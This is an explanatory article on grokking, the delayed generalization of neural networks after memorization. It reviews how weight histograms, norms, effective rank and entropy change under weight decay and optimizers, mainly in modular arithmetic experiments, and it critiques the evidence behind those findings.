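# How neural network weights change between memorization and late generalization

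## Memorization, late generalization and how weights are measured

Some neural networks fit their training data early, stay near chance on unseen examples for thousands more steps, and then learn to answer those too. This pattern is called grokking. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described it, using small networks that learned tables of arithmetic. Networks usually improve on seen and unseen data together. The delay in grokking lets researchers save the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at points between the two improvements and examine how a memorizing network becomes a generalizing one.

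### Modular addition

Most of the evidence comes from modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Researchers replace the 12 hours with a prime number p. The network receives two numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and must give the remainder of a + b after division by p. There are p² possible pairs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which gives 12,769 pairs. They trained on 30% of the pairs and tested on the rest.

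The network sees each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input reveals that 5 lies between 4 and 6, and Power and colleagues compared the task to filling in a Sudoku. A network can store the training entries one by one, which gives it no help with the missing ones, or it can find the rule behind the whole table. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the contrast as one of size, with p² separate entries on one side and a single shared operation on the other. Both solutions reach perfect training accuracy. (The rule that networks usually find amounts to adding angles on circles.)

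The delay is visible when training accuracy and held-out accuracy are plotted together. In the best-known run of Power and colleagues, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 reached close to perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the held-out half until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become near perfect on it. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalized sooner, after around 10,000 passes through the training set.

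The memorization step is the first step at which training accuracy reaches about 99%. The grokking onset is the first step at which test accuracy reaches 95%, and the plateau is the period between the memorization step and the rise in test accuracy. Thresholds vary a little between studies. For example, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) puts the onset at 90%. In some very long runs, test accuracy falls again after the onset (late collapse).

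The length of the plateau depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues measured this by training networks to compose permutations of five objects. When they trained on 25–30% of the possible compositions, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training set tended to fall slightly. With much more data, training and validation accuracy rise nearly together, so grokking does not occur.

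### Weight matrices, gradient descent and weight decay

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a grid of weights called a weight matrix. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, describe a small network for addition modulo 67. It has two 24-by-67 matrices, for a total of 3,216 weights. Inputs a and b each select a column of the first matrix. The network adds the two columns and replaces negative entries in the sum with zero. It then uses the second matrix to turn the resulting 24 numbers into 67 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

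Training begins from random weights. A loss function measures how badly the scores match the correct answers, and the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which it would rise if each weight grew. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights together, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Adam, a widely used refinement, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight with a tiny but steady gradient therefore moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. This matters on the plateau, where the training loss is almost zero and the gradients are very small.

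Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, combined it with Adam in a method they named AdamW:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η · m/(√v + ε)

In this formula, m is the averaged gradient, v the averaged squared gradient, ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ the weight decay setting. This is the form used in the software library PyTorch, where, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) points out, decay enters only through the product of η and λ. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so each step removed 0.1% of every weight. A weight with no gradient would lose half its size in about 690 steps and would have less than a ten-thousandth of it left after 10,000. The gradient must therefore have kept rebuilding any weight that is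 still large at the end of such a plateau.

An older alternative to AdamW's weight decay adds the sum of squared weights to the loss as a penalty. The two methods are equivalent under plain gradient descent, but Loshchilov and Hutter showed that they differ under Adam. Adam divides the penalty's gradient, along with the rest of the gradient, by each weight's typical gradient size, so weights with large typical gradients shrink proportionally less than they would under AdamW. Some grokking studies still use the penalty, and their decay settings are not comparable with those of AdamW runs.

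Weight decay makes grokking much more likely but isn't strictly necessary. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) pooled runs of transformers, the type of network behind large language models, over four operations and two model sizes. Seven of 40 runs grokked at a decay of 0.003, and all 40 did at 0.07. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularization, meaning any technique that discourages a network from merely fitting its training data. Yet Power and colleagues produced their million-step grokking curve using Adam with no weight decay.

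### Why the loss keeps falling after memorization

Most grokking studies train with cross-entropy loss. The network turns its logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. That probability can approach 1 but never reaches it, so the loss can always be reduced further.

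Once a network answers correctly, it can still reduce its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its logits, without changing its answer. For example, if a task has three possible answers with logits of 2, 0 and 0, and the first is correct, that answer has a probability of 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. Doubling all the logits cuts the loss to 0.036, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.0007. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that once training accuracy reaches 100%, the gradient aligns strongly with the direction that scales up the logits, which usually means scaling up the existing weights. On the plateau, cross-entropy therefore pushes the weights to grow, and weight decay counteracts this growth.

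Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, worked out where the two forces balance. They write the loss as log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is now the margin by which the correct logit exceeds the others combined. In their runs on addition modulo 31, the margin levelled off near 18 with weight decay and kept climbing without it. They also found that at a margin of about 16.6, standard code in 32-bit arithmetic rounds the loss to zero. This rounding can trigger sudden spikes in the loss and large jumps in the weights, so an abrupt change in weight statistics late in training may come from the arithmetic rather than from a new solution.

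Squared-error loss penalizes the squared distance between each score and a fixed target, such as 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Once the scores match their targets, the loss is zero and scaling them up increases it, so this loss has no such outward push. Both losses remain in use. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) reports the same dynamics on modular addition in a simple network with squared error and in a transformer with cross-entropy. A finding about weight size under one loss still needs to be checked under the other.

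### Measures of the weights

The simplest summary of a network's weights is a histogram, which counts how many weights fall into each range of values. Its variance is the average squared distance of the weights from their mean. Its kurtosis is the average fourth power of that distance, divided by the variance squared. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when most weights are close to the mean but a few are far from it.

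The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. When the weights average about zero, the norm gives the same information as the variance, but kurtosis can distinguish sets of weights that match on both. For example, the weights 1, 1, −1, −1 and the weights 1.41, −1.41, 0, 0 both have norm 2 and variance 1, but their kurtosis is 1 and 2, respectively.

Unlike the measures above, singular values depend on where each weight sits in its matrix. They are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along its principal directions. The ordinary rank counts the singular values that are not exactly zero, which in a trained network is usually all of them. In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli proposed a continuous alternative, the exponential of the entropy H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values.

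Four equal singular values each have a share of one quarter, so the entropy is log 4 and the effective rank is 4. For the values 10, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.77 for the largest and 0.077 for each of the others, so the entropy is 0.79 and the effective rank is about 2.2. The matrix still acts in four directions, but one dominates. Norm and effective rank can change independently. The squared norm of a matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values, so four singular values of 5.07 give the same norm as 10, 1, 1 and 1, but an effective rank of 4 instead of about 2.2.

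Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant changes its norm and variance but not its kurtosis or effective rank, so uniform shrinkage by weight decay cannot lower the effective rank by itself. Measures that depend on scale can mislead badly. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) found a correlation of −0.80 between changes in a geometric measure of a network's internal activity and changes in test accuracy during grokking. Most of that correlation came from the shrinkage that weight decay produces. With a scale-free version of the measure, the correlation was −0.33, which the paper does not count as a finding.

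A scale-free measure can still fall for opposite reasons. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, estimated the complexity of fluctuations in the weight norm of image classifiers. The estimate fell both when they froze layers, which concentrated the weight updates in fewer directions, and when they held half the weights at zero, which spread the updates over more directions.

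### Gradual change, sudden change and causes

The central question is whether the weights change gradually during the plateau or reorganize when generalization begins, and which of these changes cause generalization. The accuracy curve cannot answer this, because accuracy depends only on which score is highest. Suppose the correct score for a test pair starts 5 below the highest incorrect score, and the gap shrinks by 0.001 per step. The answer stays wrong for 5,000 steps and then becomes correct, even though the weights never change abruptly. If many pairs reach this point at about the same time, test accuracy rises sharply.

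Nanda and colleagues argue that this is roughly what happens, with a generalizing mechanism growing steadily while test performance stays flat. Pearce and colleagues used a simpler task with strings of 1s and 0s and saw most of a small network's weights move smoothly from memorizing values to generalizing ones. But the timing differs from one statistic to another. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, and found it still falling at least 10,000 steps after the onset. Effective rank at the onset did not distinguish two of Truong's settings, which had values of about 46 and 48 then but ended near 42 and 12 after further training. The setting that stayed high had generalized only partially.

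The fact that weights concentrate in fewer neurons as a network comes to generalize does not show that the concentration causes generalization. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly a layer's outgoing weights were spread over its neurons, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. The value fell from 0.997 when the network first fitted its training set to between 0.59 and 0.67 when test accuracy reached 95%, then barely moved. When they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a learning signal of equal size, the weights ended up almost evenly spread (0.99). Test accuracy still reached 97.6%, compared with 99.8% in ordinary training, so the network in this experiment could generalize without the concentration.

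### Controls

A statistic may drift during the plateau simply because training or weight decay continues. Distinguishing this drift from changes tied to generalization requires runs that memorize and never generalize. In one such case, Power and colleagues' networks did not generalize on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

The easiest control to build is a run without weight decay, but it lacks both the generalization and the weight shrinkage of a grokking run, so the comparison confounds the two. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) addressed this by adding operations that fail to generalize even with decay. Its statistic, which tracks how far weight updates concentrate in a few directions, showed the expected decline in all 12 grokking runs, in none of the 12 runs on the same operations without decay, and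 in one of the six runs that had decay but did not grok. Decay alone seldom produced the decline, but the evidence for this is limited to six runs on different operations.

A tighter control reproduces only the suspected cause. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes an extra training term that made generalization happen up to 2.75 times sooner and also raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. To test whether the norm was responsible, the experimenters imposed the same norm history on ordinary training from the same initial weights, and none of the 15 runs generalized.

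Random labels are another kind of control because they leave no rule to find. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that standard image networks fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, so a perfect fit is not evidence of generalization. The weights can still differ between the two cases. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) compared networks trained with real and shuffled labels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both fitted more than 99% of the training data, but test accuracy was 98.3% with real labels and 9.9% with shuffled ones. The normalized effective rank of the input layer was 0.61 and 0.47, respectively. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the reverse for inner layers, where true labels gave low rank and random labels much higher rank. Together,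 these results show that low rank cannot simply be equated with generalization.

Grokking studies use random labels less often. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* includes 15 runs with random labels. Their diagnostic signal differed from that of the addition runs by a statistically significant (p = 0.009) but small amount, so much of the signal evidently arises even when there is no rule to learn.

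## How the histogram of individual weights changes

A histogram of the weights shows how their values are distributed, but not where each weight is in the network. Few grokking studies have plotted one. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (Salah and Yevick, 2025) has the most detailed set, for a small network that learns addition modulo 53.

### Different histograms in different layers

The network looks up an embedding for each of its two inputs, joins the embeddings, and passes them through a layer of 256 neurons and then an output layer. The 256 neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. All weights start from normal distributions with mean zero. Salah and Yevick trained on half the table with AdamW. Training accuracy reached its maximum after about 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and test accuracy began to rise at about 450, so the plateau was short.

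After grokking, the embedding values formed two symmetric peaks near −0.4 and 0.4. The next layer's weights stayed roughly normally distributed but gained a peak at zero. In the output layer, most weights lay between 0 and 0.2, with a long tail of negative values. The spread of the embedding values and output weights grew during training and then levelled off, while the output layer's mean moved away from zero.

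A single figure for the whole network can hide these differences, because it can fall even while one layer's weights spread out, as they did in Salah and Yevick's embeddings. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) tracked one such figure, the root-mean-square weight, which equals the standard deviation when the mean is zero. In all six of its configurations, this figure fell from between 0.1 and 0.4 to a low plateau, and the networks grokked near the bottom of the fall.

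The rule that the network learns probably explains the two embedding peaks. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives an exact set of weights for modular addition, in which each weight is a cosine of the input number with a random phase. A cosine changes slowly near its highest and lowest points, so its values cluster there. About 29% of the values have a magnitude above 90% of the amplitude, and only 6% have a magnitude below 10% of it. Cosines with an amplitude of about 0.4 would therefore produce peaks near −0.4 and 0.4. The cosine values have a kurtosis of 1.5, half that of a normal distribution. This explanation works only if a single frequency dominates each position in the embedding, because a sum of several cosines looks much closer to normal. Salah and Yevick themselves attribute the peaks to symmetries in the data.

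They also froze the embeddings at their initial values. The histogram kept the shape of a normal distribution, and the network did not grok. Freezing prevents every change to the embeddings, so the experiment shows that they must change in some way for the network to grok, but not whether their histogram must develop two peaks.

The shifted mean of the output layer is weaker evidence about generalization. Salah and Yevick suggest that the output weights grow to compensate for neurons that ReLU has silenced. *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov et al., 2026) identifies a more general cause of shifted means in layers that follow a ReLU. Early in training, when the outputs are still random, a more active neuron tends to make them larger and raise the loss, so gradient descent pushes the weights toward negative values. This drift occurred even in networks trained on random inputs with random targets,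 where there is nothing to generalize. The first layer, whose inputs had not passed through a ReLU, did not drift.

### Shifted and widened starting distributions

Salah and Yevick then varied the scale of the initial weights. When they multiplied the weights by 7, the histograms of all layers contracted at the start of training. The delay before generalization grew almost in proportion to the multiplier, but the embedding histogram still ended with peaks near −0.4 and 0.4.

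In another run, every weight started between 0.4 and 0.8. As training accuracy began to rise, the embedding values moved toward zero and their distribution became roughly normal. The values then spread out and split into two peaks during the plateau, before test accuracy increased.

Shifting the starting weights changed the delay between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy. Compared with starting weights between −0.2 and 0.2, starting weights between 0.4 and 0.8 or between 1.2 and 1.6 shortened the delay, while those between 1.6 and 2 left test accuracy much lower. Shifting only the embeddings, or only the other layers, lengthened the delay. The starting histogram thus affected when the network generalized much more than it affected the final shape of the embeddings. The peaks did, however, move closer to zero with stronger weight decay or fewer neurons.

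### The classification layer of a small language model

In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied how many training examples a network needs before it generalizes. One of their networks was a one-layer transformer that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. To induce grokking, they multiplied the initial weights by 10 and used a weight decay of 0.01. Test accuracy stayed near 50% until about step 350,000, then rose to about 87%.

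They plotted the weights of the classification layer, which turns the transformer's final features into a score for each class, at six stages:

- **Initialization (step 0).** The weights vary widely.
- **Memorizing (step 15,000).** The range narrows and the weight norm falls as the network starts to fit the training reviews.
- **Fully memorized (step 20,000).** The weights grow again and several pronounced peaks appear.
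- **Plateau.** The norm falls and the fluctuations among the weights become smaller.
- **Grokking.** The weights settle into a fixed range as test accuracy reaches about 85%.
- **End of training.** The values shrink further but stay within a fixed range.

Zhu and colleagues interpret the peaks at step 20,000 as the network assigning separate weights to individual examples. This cannot be literally true of the classification layer, because it has only about 256 weights (128 features times two classes) and the training set has 21,072 reviews.

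The later narrowing also has a simpler explanation, which is weight decay. Zhu and colleagues argue that the gradient is close to zero once the network has memorized its data, leaving weight decay as the main influence. With their learning rate of 0.001, AdamW shrinks each weight by one part in 100,000 per step, so a weight with no gradient would shrink to about 4% of its size between steps 20,000 and 350,000. This would narrow the histogram whether or not the network later generalized, and the plots do not include a network that failed to generalize for comparison.

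### How weight decay changes the shape

With weight decay alone, AdamW shrinks all weights by the same factor, which narrows the histogram without changing its shape. If the shape changes, gradient updates must have changed some weights by a different proportion than others.

This reasoning does not apply to Adam with a squared-weight penalty in the loss. If a weight's only gradient comes from the penalty, Adam's rescaling moves the weight toward zero at a nearly constant speed, regardless of the weight's size. Small weights reach zero first and accumulate there, so the histogram's shape changes even when the training data have no influence.

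A constructed example shows what AdamW does when the gradient maintains only some of the weights. Suppose all the weights in a layer start from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The gradient keeps 10% of them at that spread and stops acting on the other 90%, which decay until their standard deviation is 0.02. The variance of the whole layer is then

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 1² ≈ 0.100

The average fourth power of a normal variable is three times its variance squared, so for the whole layer it is

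3 × (0.9 × 0.02⁴ + 0.1 × 1⁴) ≈ 0.300

The kurtosis is now about 30 (the fourth moment, 0.300, divided by the square of the variance, 0.100), up from 3 at the start. About 89% of the weights lie within 0.05 of zero, compared with 13% in a normal distribution with the same variance. About 3% of the weights are larger than 1 in absolute value, roughly 20 times the share in that normal distribution.

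The tails become heavy without any large weight growing. If each step removes 0.1% of every undefended weight, as in the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, the kurtosis changes as follows:

| Steps since the gradient stopped | Standard deviation of the decaying 90% | Kurtosis of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 690 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 1,390 | 0.25 | 12.7 |
| 2,300 | 0.1 | 25.3 |
| 3,910 | 0.02 | 29.8 |

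This process is gradual throughout and would fit easily within a plateau of 10,000 steps. It could also explain the layer in Salah and Yevick's network whose histogram kept a normal shape and gained a peak at zero. One theory of grokking also predicts a mixture of normal distributions.

However, a few weights that grow very large also produce high kurtosis, so high kurtosis alone does not identify the cause. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found individual weights as extreme as −14.78 after a network had lost its ability to generalize.

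### Absolute weight entropy

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, condensed the distribution of weights in a layer into one number, the absolute weight entropy:

H(W) = −Σ |wᵢⱼ| log |wᵢⱼ|

The sum runs over every weight in the matrix. Golechha measured the entropy in a three-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, with initial weights at 8 times their usual size. The entropy stayed flat while the network overfitted and fell sharply when it generalized. Golechha then subtracted a small multiple of the squared weights from the loss, which made the weight norm rise during generalization, but the entropy still fell. Golechha concluded that entropy tracks generalization better than the norm does, and that lower entropy reflects a more concentrated distribution of weights.

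The formula does not fully support that interpretation. Entropy is defined for shares that add up to 1, like those used to calculate effective rank. Golechha's version uses the raw weights, so it depends on their scale. A weight's contribution rises until its size reaches about 0.37, then falls, and becomes negative above 1. So the total can drop either because small weights shrink or because large weights grow.

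This matters for Golechha's experiment. For an m-by-n matrix with weights spread evenly between −a and a, the paper derives an entropy of

H = mn · (a/4 − (a/2) log a)

This expression is highest when a is about 0.61. The middle layer of Golechha's network has 200 × 200 weights. If they start at 8 times PyTorch's default range, a is about 0.57 and H is about 12,100, almost the maximum. Halving every weight would lower H to about 10,000, and doubling every weight would lower it to about 8,500. Uniform rescaling in either direction can therefore lower the entropy without changing the shape of the histogram. The fall in entropy in both experiments, one with a shrinking norm and one with a growing norm, does not by itself show that the weights became more concentrated. Dividing each weight by the total before calculating the entropy would distinguish concentration from rescaling.

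Other studies found different timing. Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, tracked a similar sum in a network for addition modulo 53. The sum fell while training accuracy rose, increased as test accuracy began to climb, and fell again only after test accuracy reached its maximum. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralGrok*, measured Golechha's entropy in transformers learning addition modulo 97. The entropy was lower in networks trained with their method for speeding up generalization, but smaller weights overall could also lower it. Prakash and Martin extended a version of the MNIST experiment to ten million steps and saw no distinct change in the entropy when test accuracy later collapsed.

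### Sparse weights and inactive neurons

Researchers often describe grokking as a change from dense, large weights to sparse ones, meaning that most weights end up at or near zero. Zhou and colleagues summarize earlier work this way, citing Pearce and colleagues among others.

Pearce and colleagues trained a network on strings of 1s and 0s in which only the first three digits determined the answer. As the network generalized, the weights attached to the other 27 digits fell to nearly zero. But they penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes small weights toward zero as hard as large ones. They note that the more usual squared penalty produced many small weights and redundant neurons. In their modular addition network, sparsity appeared only after they converted each neuron's weights into frequencies, because a cosine uses one frequency but has few values close to zero.

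In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) found sparsity in the raw weights. They trained a network with four hidden layers to sort simulated magnets, each an 8-by-8 grid of up and down spins, into four energy bands. Between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, as the network grokked, the share of weights smaller than 0.01 rose in the matrices connecting the hidden layers, with the largest rise in the deepest layers.

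A fixed cutoff such as 0.01 has the same weakness as Golechha's entropy, since uniform shrinkage also pushes weights below the cutoff. But AdamW's uniform decay cannot explain the growth in sparsity here. With the learning rate and weight decay both set to 0.0005 and one update per epoch, it would have removed less than 1% of each weight in 25,000 epochs. The comparison run showed no growth in sparsity and no grokking, but it is less informative because it had both smaller initial weights and no weight decay.

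Some weights shrink almost to zero. In their 2024 experiments, Salah and Yevick found output weights below 10⁻⁴¹ long after grokking, with no loss of test accuracy. At a decay of 0.1% per step, a weight of 0.1 with no gradient would take about 92,000 steps to become that small, so weights can keep shrinking long after the network has generalized. Sparsity among the weights that contribute to the output may develop closer to the onset of generalization. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) credits Merrill and colleagues with observing that the two coincide, though this result concerns sparse subnetworks more than the histogram as a whole.

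Neurons can be inactive without having sparse weights, and vice versa. A ReLU neuron is inactive on an example when its total input is negative, which makes it output zero. If all its incoming signals are positive and all its weights are −1, it is always inactive, although none of its weights is near zero. A neuron with a single positive weight and hundreds of zeros can be active on every example. The negative drift that Shvetsov and colleagues describe makes neurons inactive through negative weights, and it left nearly 90% of ReLU outputs at zero in a small language model.

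The evidence on inactive neurons during grokking is inconsistent. In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Salah and Yevick state that the share of inactive neurons falls during generalization, which seems to contradict the claim of growing sparsity. But in describing the measurement, they report that the share fell quickly during memorization, reached a minimum and then rose in later epochs. Golechha found that the share of near-zero neuron outputs levelled off just before grokking. In Prakash and Martin's network without weight decay, the share generally kept rising through generalization and into the late collapse, with a slight dip near the best test accuracy. None of these results shows whether the weights became sparser.

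### Changes that a histogram cannot detect

Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix leaves its histogram, norm and kurtosis unchanged but destroys the relationships between entries that the computation depends on. Prakash and Martin use such shuffles to separate the effects of unusually large weights from the effects of how the weights are arranged. In a modular addition network, the histogram of a shuffled embedding would keep its peaks near −0.4 and 0.4, but the embedding's values would no longer follow a cosine across the input numbers.

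The histogram can also change without affecting how well the network generalizes. In Salah and Yevick's 2025 network, the embeddings feed directly into a weight matrix. Rotating all the embedding vectors together and applying the opposite rotation to that matrix would leave every output and the weight norm unchanged. But each position in the embedding would then mix several cosines, so the histogram's two peaks would blur toward a normal curve.

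## Whether the total weight norm falls or rises

When training includes weight decay, the weight norm usually falls between memorization and generalization. Without weight decay, the norm often rises, and some networks still generalize late. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a falling norm causes generalization or just accompanies it.

### Omnigrok and the band of good norms

The best-known account based on the norm is *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). They first measured how training and test loss depend on the norm alone. For each norm, they trained a network while rescaling its weights back to that norm after every step, and recorded both final losses.

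Training loss is L-shaped when plotted against the weight norm. It is high when the norm is too small for the network to fit its data, then drops to near zero and stays there as the norm grows. Test loss is U-shaped and is lowest in a middle range that Liu and colleagues call the Goldilocks zone. Above this range, training loss is near zero but test loss is high, so the network has memorized without generalizing.

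These curves lead to a prediction about the length of the plateau. A network that starts with a large norm w₀ quickly finds a nearby setting that fits the training data. The gradient then almost vanishes, and weight decay shrinks the norm exponentially until it reaches the band at norm w_c. This takes a time of about

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

where γ is the rate of decay, so halving the decay doubles the wait. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned to reproduce the outputs of another small network. With initial weights at twice the usual size, it failed to generalize without decay, generalized late with weak decay and generalized early with strong decay. With initial weights at half the usual size, it always generalized early.

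They then induced grokking on MNIST, where it does not normally occur, by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplying the initial weights by a constant. The network fitted the training images quickly, and its test accuracy improved much later. A network that classified film reviews showed a weaker version of the effect when its initial weights were six times the usual size. It overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000.

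Addition modulo p produces grokking even with ordinary initial weights, so it needs a further explanation. Liu and colleagues argue that memorizing takes a larger weight norm than generalizing because, while the embeddings are random, the rest of the network has to handle about p² separate cases, but only about p once the embeddings reflect the order of the numbers. In their one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113, the norm rose as the network memorized, peaked while it was overfitted, and fell below its initial value as it generalized.

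Two results from Liu and colleagues suggest that something besides weight decay can end a plateau. In a network trained to predict a property of molecules, with initial weights three times the usual size and no weight decay, test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000. On MNIST, networks with very weak decay generalized sooner than the formula predicts. They attribute both results to implicit regularization, a tendency of training itself to favor some solutions over others.

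### How far the norm falls under weight decay

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, recorded the weight norm every 100 steps in networks with two hidden layers that learned addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Of the 20 configurations, 14 had a real gap between the memorization step and the grokking onset. In all 14, the norm was lower at the onset. The median ratio of the onset norm to the memorization norm was 0.42, with an interquartile range of 0.31 to 0.54.

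Kataria conjectures that a network generalizes once its norm has fallen to a fixed fraction of its value at memorization, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. The data do not establish such a threshold. About a quarter of the 14 networks generalized at a ratio of 0.54 or higher, above the proposed range. The spread in these ratios also represents a large difference in training time. If the norm shrank by a constant percentage per step, falling from 0.54 to 0.31 would take about 90% as long as falling from 1 to 0.54.

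Kataria also found that networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner, while the norm at the memorization step did not predict when a network would grok (correlation 0.06). However, every run used AdamW with a weight decay between 0.1 and 3, so we would expect the norm to fall whether or not this helped the network generalize. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, decay alone would cut the norm to 42% of its value in about 870 steps. All 14 networks generalized, so the results do not show how far the norm falls in a network that memorizes and never generalizes.

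Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, found a larger fall in small transformers. The squared norm at memorization was 7.5 to 28.5 times the squared norm after grokking, so the norm fell to 19–37% of its earlier value. They measured the lower norm after grokking, while Kataria measured it at the onset of grokking, which may account for part of the difference.

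Findings about the norm before the plateau are less consistent. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the norm appeared to fall from the start of training, but it was recorded only every 2,000 steps. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports a peak near step 340, during memorization, which measurements that far apart would miss.

### Networks that grok while the norm rises

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained one-layer transformers using Adam with no weight decay. The networks generalized even though their weight norm rose continuously. They conclude that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm.

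These networks, however, were trained with knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns partly from the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher had already grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113, using 35% of the table. The student learned the same operation modulo 107, with a loss that penalized both wrong answers and departures from the teacher's output probabilities. When trained on 20% of its own table, the student generalized with or without weight decay. Networks trained on the same 20% without a teacher failed to generalize even after 30,000 iterations.

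In the most relevant comparison, networks trained without a teacher on 30% of the table grokked with weight decay but had not grokked without it after 15,000 iterations. The experiment therefore shows that a network can reach a generalizing solution while its norm grows, but not that a network that has memorized its data can find that solution unaided under the same conditions.

Other studies found counterexamples in networks trained without a teacher. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a network on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97. Instead of weight decay, they penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values. The network generalized late, and the weight norm increased. The penalized sum can fall while the norm rises, because the penalty favors a few large weights over many moderate ones. For example, the weights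 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an absolute sum of 4 and a norm of 2, while 3, 0, 0 and 0 have an absolute sum of 3 and a norm of 3.

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images with no weight decay. Test accuracy climbed after about 100,000 steps, peaked at around one million and had collapsed by ten million. The weight norm rose throughout, so its direction did not distinguish the gain of generalization from its loss. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues also obtained grokking with a rising norm in a regression task.

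The MNIST experiment in which Golechha rewarded large weights is less obvious, because the listed settings still include a weight decay of 0.01. The reward was only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the sum of squared weights, but Adam magnifies very small gradients. With PyTorch's default ε of 10⁻⁸ and a training gradient close to zero, the reward would push each weight away from zero about four times as strongly as decay pulled it toward zero. This would explain why the norm rose from about 100 to several hundred despite the decay.

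### Slingshots

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) examined how grokking can happen without weight decay. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with Adam, following Power and colleagues' setup. The network fitted its training data by about step 300, but validation accuracy started to improve only after step 100,000.

Thilak and colleagues observed that after memorization, the norm of the last layer went through repeated cycles, which they call slingshots. In each cycle, the norm grew rapidly while the training loss stayed low and the network's internal features hardly changed. Then the loss spiked, and the network briefly misclassified some training examples. The norm stopped growing and the features changed quickly until the next cycle began. In runs without explicit regularization, grokking occurred almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots.

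They suspect that the instability depends on ε, the constant in the denominator of Adam's update. Suppose the loss forms a valley with curvature a. At a distance d from the bottom, the gradient is a·d. Once gradients are far smaller than ε, Adam's step is about η·a·d/ε. A step longer than 2d lands farther from the bottom than it started, so training is stable only if

a < 2ε/η

With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of 0.001, the curvature must stay below 0.00002. In the experiments, curvature spiked at about the time the norm stopped growing. Larger values of ε removed the slingshots, and with ε at 10⁻⁵ the network showed no sign of generalizing after 500,000 steps.

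This test does not isolate the effect of slingshots, because ε also affects the size of ordinary steps. For gradients well below 10⁻⁸, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ makes each step about a thousand times smaller. The network may have failed to generalize because its weights barely moved during the plateau. Some runs also had slingshots but did not grok, so slingshots are not sufficient for grokking. The loss spikes may come from the rounding errors that Barron and colleagues described.

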